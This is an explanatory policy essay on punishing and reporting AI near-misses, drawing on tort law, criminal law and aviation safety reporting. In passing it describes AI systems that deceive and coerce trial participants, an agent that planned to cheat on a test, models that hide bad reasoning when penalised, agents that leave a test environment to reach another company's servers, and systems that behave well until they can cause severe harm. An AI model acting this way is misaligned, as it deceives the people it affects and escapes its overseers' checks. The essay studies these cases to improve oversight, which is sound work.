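Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use lawsuits to deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion. Developers therefore have too little financial reason to prevent anything much worse, and nobody can sue after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts collect the money earlier by awarding punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe.

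He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer can compensate them, but before the trial it couldn't have been sure that a system willing to do this wouldn't do something worse.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages:

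*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the victim's own compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total for all the harm the developer can pay for. The *E* terms measure how closely an injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve a victim's expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average across all compensable harms.

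Suppose the system had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is an expected 100 deaths, and at $10 million a life, *N* is $1 billion. If 200 patients each suffered $500,000 of harm, and those harms were all closely and equally tied to the larger risk, each patient would receive $5 million in punitive damages as well as the $500,000. The developer would pay $1.1 billion instead of $100 million.

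Weil calls such cases near-misses, but each requires a victim who can sue. Nobody could sue over the electricity company's blocked update, however dangerous it was. His proposal would greatly increase the damages owed for a small harm, but would not penalize an event that, by luck, caused no harm.

American courts also seem unlikely to adopt it on their own. They generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, Weil concedes that there is no precedent for basing such damages on risks that never materialised. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. He would also like developers to be liable without proof of carelessness, and to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous.

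Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the threat of such damages would make developers safer. Small harms associated with catastrophic risks may be hard to find, and courts would be inconsistent in estimating how the two are connected. A developer might decide that good lawyers are a less risky investment than safety research.

Trout proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based fee before each large training run. Independent experts and the developers would estimate the risk in a regular survey that pays for honest and informative answers. The government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, so the developer would gain nothing by playing down the danger. Luck would have almost no effect on the fee, because developers would pay it whether their models caused a disaster, a near-miss or no trouble. However, Trout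 acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. A developer that became careless just after a survey also wouldn't pay more until the next one.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did things that would have been crimes if a human had done them, but that no existing offence squarely fits. He proposes a new offence modelled on a British law. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud by people acting for it unless it had reasonable procedures to stop them.

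A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use alone would count as deployment. The company could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the AI system or anyone at the company intended the harm, which avoids the main difficulty in treating an AI near-miss as a criminal attempt. Slabe expects few convictions. He mainly wants companies to know that they may have to defend their safeguards in public.

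Slabe asks "how many near misses will be tolerated", but the offence he proposes wouldn't cover any that stayed below the harm threshold, so the electricity company would never have to explain its safeguards to a court. Replacing "caused harm" with "created a serious risk of harm" would fix this. British health and safety law already punishes creating a risk and makes the employer prove that it did what was reasonably practicable.

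### Who decides how likely the harm was?

All of these schemes except Slabe's require someone to estimate the chance of a harm that didn't occur. The NRC can do this because it has a detailed model of each plant and decades of records on how often equipment fails. AI regulators have no comparable models or records. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that many experts think advanced AI could soon cause major catastrophes, but that there is little consensus.

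Weil answers, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that any programme to reduce AI risk has to assume something about the size of the risk. That is true, but a law that requires a safety test needs only a rough assumption, while a fine equal to the expected harm needs a number. He also told AXRP that juries don't have to be accurate in each case as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is plausible for a company that faces many cases, but a single bad estimate could bankrupt a company that faces only one case.

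Garoupa and Obidzinski conclude in *The Scope of Punishment* that when people disagree about the probability of harm, the choice between punishing acts and punishing harm depends on whether the enforcer or the typical offender is better informed. AI developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours waiting for harm, but developers could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours penalising risk. A sensible compromise would be to use ordinary liability for harms a developer can pay for and risk-based penalties only for greater dangers. Even a poor estimate of the potential harm is often enough to tell which category an event belongs in.

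Hindsight makes the estimates less accurate. Weil would tell juries to use the risk a reasonable person would have estimated before the release. That may not be enough, because in the flood experiment even an expert's figure didn't fully correct people's view of the risk. Trout's survey could supply an estimate that was made before the event and didn't come only from the company.

### Fines that are too high

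A fine based on too high an estimate of the risk can stop a company from doing something worthwhile. Suppose a medical model would bring $30 million in benefits, all of which go to its developer, and has an expected harm of $10 million. If a regulator overestimates the risk tenfold and charges $100 million, the developer won't release the model, and society loses a net benefit of $20 million. Shavell shows that this danger is smaller when penalties apply only to unreasonable conduct, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing. Britain's law and Slabe's defence both work this way. But this protection depends on courts correctly judging what was reasonable, and AI has few settled standards to compare a company with.

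A company could also pay twice for the same risk. Suppose a developer creates a 2% chance of $5 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million, and can afford to pay for all of it. If it is fined $100 million for the risk and must pay another $5 billion if the harm occurs, its expected cost is $200 million. The law could avoid this by deducting the earlier fine from any later one, and by fining risk only where the developer couldn't pay for the harm.

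Equal penalties for near-misses and harms might also give a company no reason to stop an incident that had already begun. Shavell considers the same problem with criminal attempts and proposes leniency for people who abandon the attempt themselves. A regulator could likewise reduce the fine for an electricity company that noticed the faulty update and cancelled it.

### Getting rid of the warnings

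Weil worries that developers would eliminate the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. His formula partly guards against this. If the developer in the drug trial cut the number of injured patients from 200 to 20 but left the larger danger unchanged, each patient would receive $50 million in punitive damages, and the total would still be $1 billion. But if the developer cut the number to zero, nobody could sue and the developer would pay nothing.

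Some dangerous AI systems may give no warning, because a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to do severe harm. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages for near-misses would not work against such risks. Trout's fee might work if the experts surveyed recognised the danger without having seen an example of it.

Fines for pure near-misses also tempt companies to hide them. British judges reduce a company's fine if it reports itself, but the reduction has to be large to make reporting worthwhile. If the full fine is $100 million and the regulator has a 25 percent chance of discovering the incident unaided, hiding it costs the company an expected $25 million. A company that cares only about money will report the incident only if the reduced fine is below $25 million.

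The regulator could instead raise the fine for hidden incidents to $400 million and set the fine for reported ones slightly below $100 million. That would keep the full deterrent, but only for companies that could pay $400 million. For a near-miss that left no trace outside the company, the chance of discovery may be closer to 1 percent, and the fine for hiding it would have to be $10 billion.

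## Reporting and investigating near-misses without blame

Few governments would fine a company $10 billion over an event that hurt nobody. A more realistic way to learn about hidden near-misses is protected reporting, which shields people who report them from some or all punishment. Its supporters think near-misses are most valuable as information, and that punishing them mainly discourages people from reporting them.

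A standard example in arguments for near-miss reporting is the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington, then descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

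A warning can be worth far more than a fine. Suppose a hundred companies use the same agent and filter as the two prescription companies. Each can expect one mistaken command a year, with a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50 million, so their combined expected loss is $50 million a year. If one company's report persuaded all of them to buy a second filter for $200,000 a year each, they would spend $20 million a year and avoid nearly all of that loss, provided the two filters didn't fail together. If fear of a $500,000 fine kept that company from reporting, the group would miss out on net savings of about $30 million a year.

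### How pilots report their own mistakes

After the TWA crash, the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976. The FAA helps fund it, but NASA runs it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA realised that people in aviation wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules against them.

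NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else who notices a safety problem sends NASA a form. A strip on the form identifies the sender.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still attached.
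3. If it reveals a hazard, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix the problem.
4. An analyst may phone the sender to clarify what happened.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the sender without keeping a copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.
6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database.

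The analysts are mostly retired controllers and mechanics and current or former pilots, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Except in cases of crime or accident, the FAA can't use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anybody. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as radar records. If it does, the pilot can produce the returned strip and avoid a fine or a suspended licence on four conditions:

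- The violation was unintentional.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA hadn't found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day when he or she knew about it or should have known.

The FAA may still record a violation, so the strip protects the pilot from the penalty but not from the finding.

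Because the protection doesn't cover accidents, it depends partly on luck. If two pilots cross a runway without permission and only one hits another plane, the lucky pilot can earn immunity, while NASA forwards the unlucky pilot's report with the name attached. This difference has a better justification than the outcome effect it resembles. Investigators will hear about a collision anyway, but a harmless mistake may leave no trace unless the pilot admits it. The FAA can offer leniency in exchange for information without claiming that the lucky pilot was less at fault. The ten factors the FAA considers when choosing a penalty include the danger to others that the person should have foreseen, but not whether anyone was hurt.

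By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 warnings, about one for every 280 reports. After one warning in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it can't order anyone to fix a problem.

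### Investigating near-misses like crashes

Pilots choose whether to report to NASA, but governments must investigate the most serious near-misses even if nobody volunteers a report. This duty comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation. It defines a serious incident as one in which an accident was highly probable, so the duty to investigate depends on the risk of an accident and applies even when no harm occurred.

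These investigations were not always compulsory. According to *Safety Occurrence Investigation*, Annex 13 still only recommended them in 2008, when a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the annex, proposed requiring them for aircraft over 2,250 kilograms. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had been investigating serious incidents since 1992, according to its *30 years of investigating serious incidents*. In the AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025), the chief inspector describes investigating both accidents and serious incidents as part of the branch's mandate under Annex 13.

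Aviation accident investigators aim only to prevent future accidents and incidents. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says that they don't apportion blame or liability, and that the country in charge of the investigation should produce a preliminary report within 30 days.

AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2025* reports that the branch received 783 notifications that year. It opened 24 formal or field investigations, looked into 56 other cases by correspondence and simply recorded another 131. About 3 percent of notifications therefore led to the most thorough kinds of investigation. An AI agency could likewise require companies to notify it of many near-misses and investigate only a few.

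The AAIB made only nine formal safety recommendations in 2025, but the industry voluntarily took 97 significant safety actions as a direct result of AAIB investigations. These totals combine accidents and near-misses, so they don't show how much the near-misses contributed. Still, companies often act after a near-miss investigation without waiting for a formal recommendation.

### What other industries suggest for AI

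Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn or to hold companies accountable, but few systems do both. Voluntary reports help people learn, but companies won't submit them to an agency that may fine the company for what it reports. A government that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

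In the nine industries, mandatory reporting usually covers severe harms, and regulators receive the reports. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. Agencies that can't punish tend to run the systems meant for learning, and people trust them more. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad, such as complaints about the FAA's own helicopter route at Reagan National Airport.

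Wei and Heim also report a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near-misses shouldn't be punished, since they caused no harm. The conclusion may be right, but avoiding harm by luck is a poor reason for leniency. If the lack of harm justified leniency, a company that hid a near-miss would deserve it as much as one that reported it. Leniency makes more sense as an exchange for information, which a company that hides a near-miss hasn't provided.

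A reporting system modeled on the ASRS won't necessarily attract participants. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for trains, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of America's 800 railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim contrast this with aviation, where the FAA involved the industry early in designing the ASRS.

Compulsory reporting can change behaviour as well as supply information. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari, who found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints about identity theft fell by about 10 percent. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. After states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent. But those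 laws concern breaches that happened, so these results may not apply to attacks that a safeguard stopped.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report less serious ones voluntarily. The list might include security breaches and unexpected malicious behaviour by a model, both of which can occur without injuring anyone. Legislators could expand it once officials had learned to handle the reports. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also support a reporting system, and say that any threshold should follow from the policy's goals.

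### Why AI is harder

NASA can hide a pilot's identity because thousands of pilots could have written the same report. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so if an anonymous report described hundreds of agents leaving a test environment to look for answers on another company's servers, most readers could guess the developer. Anonymity would work better for the many businesses that use AI agents, like the two prescription companies, and for individual employees of a large developer.

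AI developers also compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Rivals might learn from a useful near-miss report how a company trains its agents, or criminals might learn how to misuse them. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. They also warn that a relationship as close as the one the FAA built with airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

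In aviation, radar data and other pilots' reports can show that an account is false. After an AI near-miss, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer can see that its model gave someone help with a weapon, but not what that person did next. The people who could see the resulting harm don't know about the conversation. If the law requires a report only after harm, both groups may lack the information to know that one is due.

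*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The authors want developers and the companies that deploy agents to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. For the first prescription company, the logs might show whether the agent had misread the database's name or had never received it. A misreading would call for a better agent, while a missing name would call for better instructions. A report that said only "the filter blocked a command" would not show which fix was needed.

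One kind of evidence is an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on a test. They also cite a finding that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Fining a company is very different from training a model, but it can also cause evidence to disappear if the fine is based on that evidence.

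A pilot usually knows when another aircraft has passed too close. But an AI company may run millions of tasks a day, and if a safeguard quietly blocks a dangerous command, nobody may notice unless someone searches the logs. Automated monitors help but miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. Those incidents had caused noticeable problems, whereas a blocked command may cause none.

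A duty to report near-misses needs to include a duty to look for them, because otherwise a company could comply by never searching its logs. The ASRS deadline is a useful model because the 10 days begin when the pilot *should* have known about the violation. An AI law could apply the same standard to anything a developer would have found in a reasonable search of its logs.

### Combining leniency with penalties

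The ASRS protects individuals, but most penalties for AI near-misses would fall on companies, so the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme is a closer model. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), an airline or repair station can avoid legal enforcement if it reports an unintentional violation immediately, before the FAA hears about it from anyone else. It must also stop the violation at once, agree on a full fix and later audit itself to check that the fix worked.

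Under a similar rule, the first prescription company could report the blocked command, install a second filter and pay no fine. It would lose this protection if managers had ignored an engineer's warning about restarts, or if someone had deleted the logs. An exception for recklessness is fair, but it gives the companies that have behaved worst the most to fear from reporting, and they may know about the most serious dangers. A regulator could still give them some reason to report by offering a smaller fine instead of full immunity.

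Immunity works best together with a penalty for failing to report. Suppose a developer's agent nearly destroys its customers' data. Fixing the fault would cost the developer $200,000, and only the customers would benefit. The fine for creating the risk is $500,000, and officials have a 5 percent chance of discovering the event on their own.

| | Without immunity | With immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $700,000 (fine and repair) | $200,000 (repair only) |
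| Cost of being caught hiding it, needed to make reporting cheaper | More than $14 million | More than $4 million |

If legal protection for employees who speak out raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent, the last figure would fall to $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53. Regulators would not need enormous fines to make companies report near-misses if companies could report them without being punished.

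However, the same immunity weakens a developer's reason to be careful. A developer could skip its safety work, report each near-miss and pay no penalty until a failure caused harm. Requiring repairs helps, because the developer has to do the work eventually. The law could also withdraw immunity when a near-miss resulted from a fault the developer had already promised to fix. The FAA's requirement of five years without a violation would be too strict for companies that run millions of agents, since almost every large developer would fail it.

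A government can also make separate bodies responsible for learning from incidents and for enforcement. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025*, from Britain's rail accident investigators, describes a system in which the regulator, the investigators and the industry are independent of one another. It attributes a large improvement in safety over 20 years to this structure and its "little bit of inbuilt conflict", though the investigators have an interest in presenting their own role as important. For AI, an independent investigator could receive protected reports, while a regulator or attorney general used evidence obtained elsewhere to pursue companies.

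For AI near-misses, there may be hardly any evidence outside the protected report. If a regulator can't use anything in the report, a developer could attach all of its logs to stop the regulator from using them. But the report isn't protected if the regulator can use everything in it. A workable rule would protect the report and any analysis written for it, but not logs that the developer had to keep anyway. The regulator could demand those logs once it had learned of the event from a customer, an employee or its own inspection.

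Secrecy also reduces political pressure to regulate. The Hugging Face hack led to inquiries and a lawsuit because people heard about it. If OpenAI could have reported it confidentially to a body like NASA, other developers might have learned the same lessons without legislators noticing. Confidential reporting suits the many small near-misses whose main value is technical. For events that put many lives at risk, the investigator should publish an account that names the company, even if the company isn't fined.

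### Deciding before the outcome is known

Removing blame doesn't stop officials from paying less attention to near-misses. An investigator with no wish to punish anyone can still see an undamaged database and decide the case isn't urgent. One remedy is to decide which events matter before anyone knows how they will turn out.

Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An official works through them in order, then decides whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. The official escalates immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, when a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone copies a model's weights without permission, or when a developer loses control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report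 even a single case of smallpox. Other near-misses lead to an alert if they reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In one of the alert cases, security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, but criminals using the same opening could have caused harm rated 4 or 5. The near-miss criterion flagged this case, which a harm-based trigger might have missed.

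Luck still affects the results. A near-miss outside the three listed kinds normally produces only an alert, while the same event with severe harm in several countries would lead to escalation. The first criterion can also exclude a near-miss too early. Gomez and colleagues' test discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Confirming AI involvement in a near-miss often requires an investigation. It would be safer to let uncertain cases pass this criterion when the possible harm was very large.

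A better feature of the framework is that it ignores intent. Gomez and colleagues left intent out partly because officials can rarely determine it when a report first arrives, and a disease outbreak needs a response whether it is natural or deliberate. But they tested the framework on only ten incidents and acknowledge that others might have judged some of them differently.

Officials need a searchable archive so they can routinely compare near-misses with similar events that did harm, as the experiments on luck suggest they should. NASA's staff already search the ASRS database for investigators. For example, they collected reports about ground movements of aircraft at New York's JFK airport for the NTSB. An AI agency with such an archive could require its staff to attach the closest harmful case to every near-miss file. The file on the first prescription company would then include a record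 of the second company's four days without prescriptions.

Who investigates also matters. In July 2026, Britain's High Court recorded that prosecutors had cited two legal authorities that didn't exist, possibly because someone had used generative AI. The false citations were copied from one document to another, but the error was discovered before the main hearing and didn't affect the outcome. The Crown Prosecution Service apologised and checked 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls this proportionate but points out that the check mainly shows whether one person had repeated the mistake. Other lawyers might be using AI in the same way, with no better protection against invented citations. An organisation that investigates itself may prefer the narrower inquiry because a careless employee is less embarrassing than a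 faulty procedure, whereas an outside investigator has less reason to limit the inquiry to one person.

Finally, someone should have to answer the investigator's findings in public. American law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply in writing to each NTSB recommendation and to explain any refusal. The controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route at Reagan National Airport had no right to a written reply. A written refusal would at least have recorded who thought the route was safe and why. But a reply doesn't guarantee action. Planes still don't have to carry the position-signal receivers that the NTSB has wanted since 2008.

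### Signs that a reporting system is failing

A large number of reports can mean that people trust the system or that they are sending it trivia. The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA called the record total a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But that year NASA issued only one warning for about every 440 reports, compared with one for every 280 over the system's history. Reports may have become less useful, or airlines may have fixed more of the obvious hazards. In February 2026, NASA issued one warning for about every 250 reports, so the decline may not have lasted.

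AI companies could produce far more reports, because software can write them automatically. Grouping reports by cause would help. If the same fault in an agent causes 3,000 blocked deletions, officials need only one file on it. Gomez and colleagues note that EU rules already require financial companies to combine related computer failures that share a cause. Grouping can also reveal a danger that no single report would show.

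A developer that reports no near-misses may be very safe, or it may not be looking for them. Officials can check by comparing the developer's reports with its customers' reports. Suppose the developer reports 60 incidents and its customers report 50, with 30 incidents appearing in both sets. The developer has then reported three fifths of the incidents its customers found. If customers are equally likely to notice incidents that the developer did and didn't report, its 60 reports are also about three fifths of the total, so there were probably around 100 incidents. For near-misses that customers can't see, inspectors would have to search a random sample of the developer's logs and count those it had missed.

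The true total could be much higher than this method suggests, because customers and developers tend to notice the same dramatic events. But even a rough estimate would be better than treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that people report 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

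The most damaging way for a reporting system to fail is to collect good reports and change nothing. People who report a danger and never hear about it again will eventually stop reporting, much as some railroads left their reporting system. An agency should therefore publish how many reports it received, how many findings led to a completed repair, and how long each repair took.

Delays can do similar damage. The airlines' trade association is worried that late accident investigations are holding back safety improvements (AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*). Annex 13 partly addresses this. If the country in charge of an investigation doesn't publish its findings promptly, another participating country can ask permission to release the safety issues itself, and should do so if it gets no answer within 30 days (IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*). A similar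 rule for AI would matter most when the country delaying publication was also home to the developer. Models improve within months, so a report published two years after a near-miss may describe a system that nobody uses any more.
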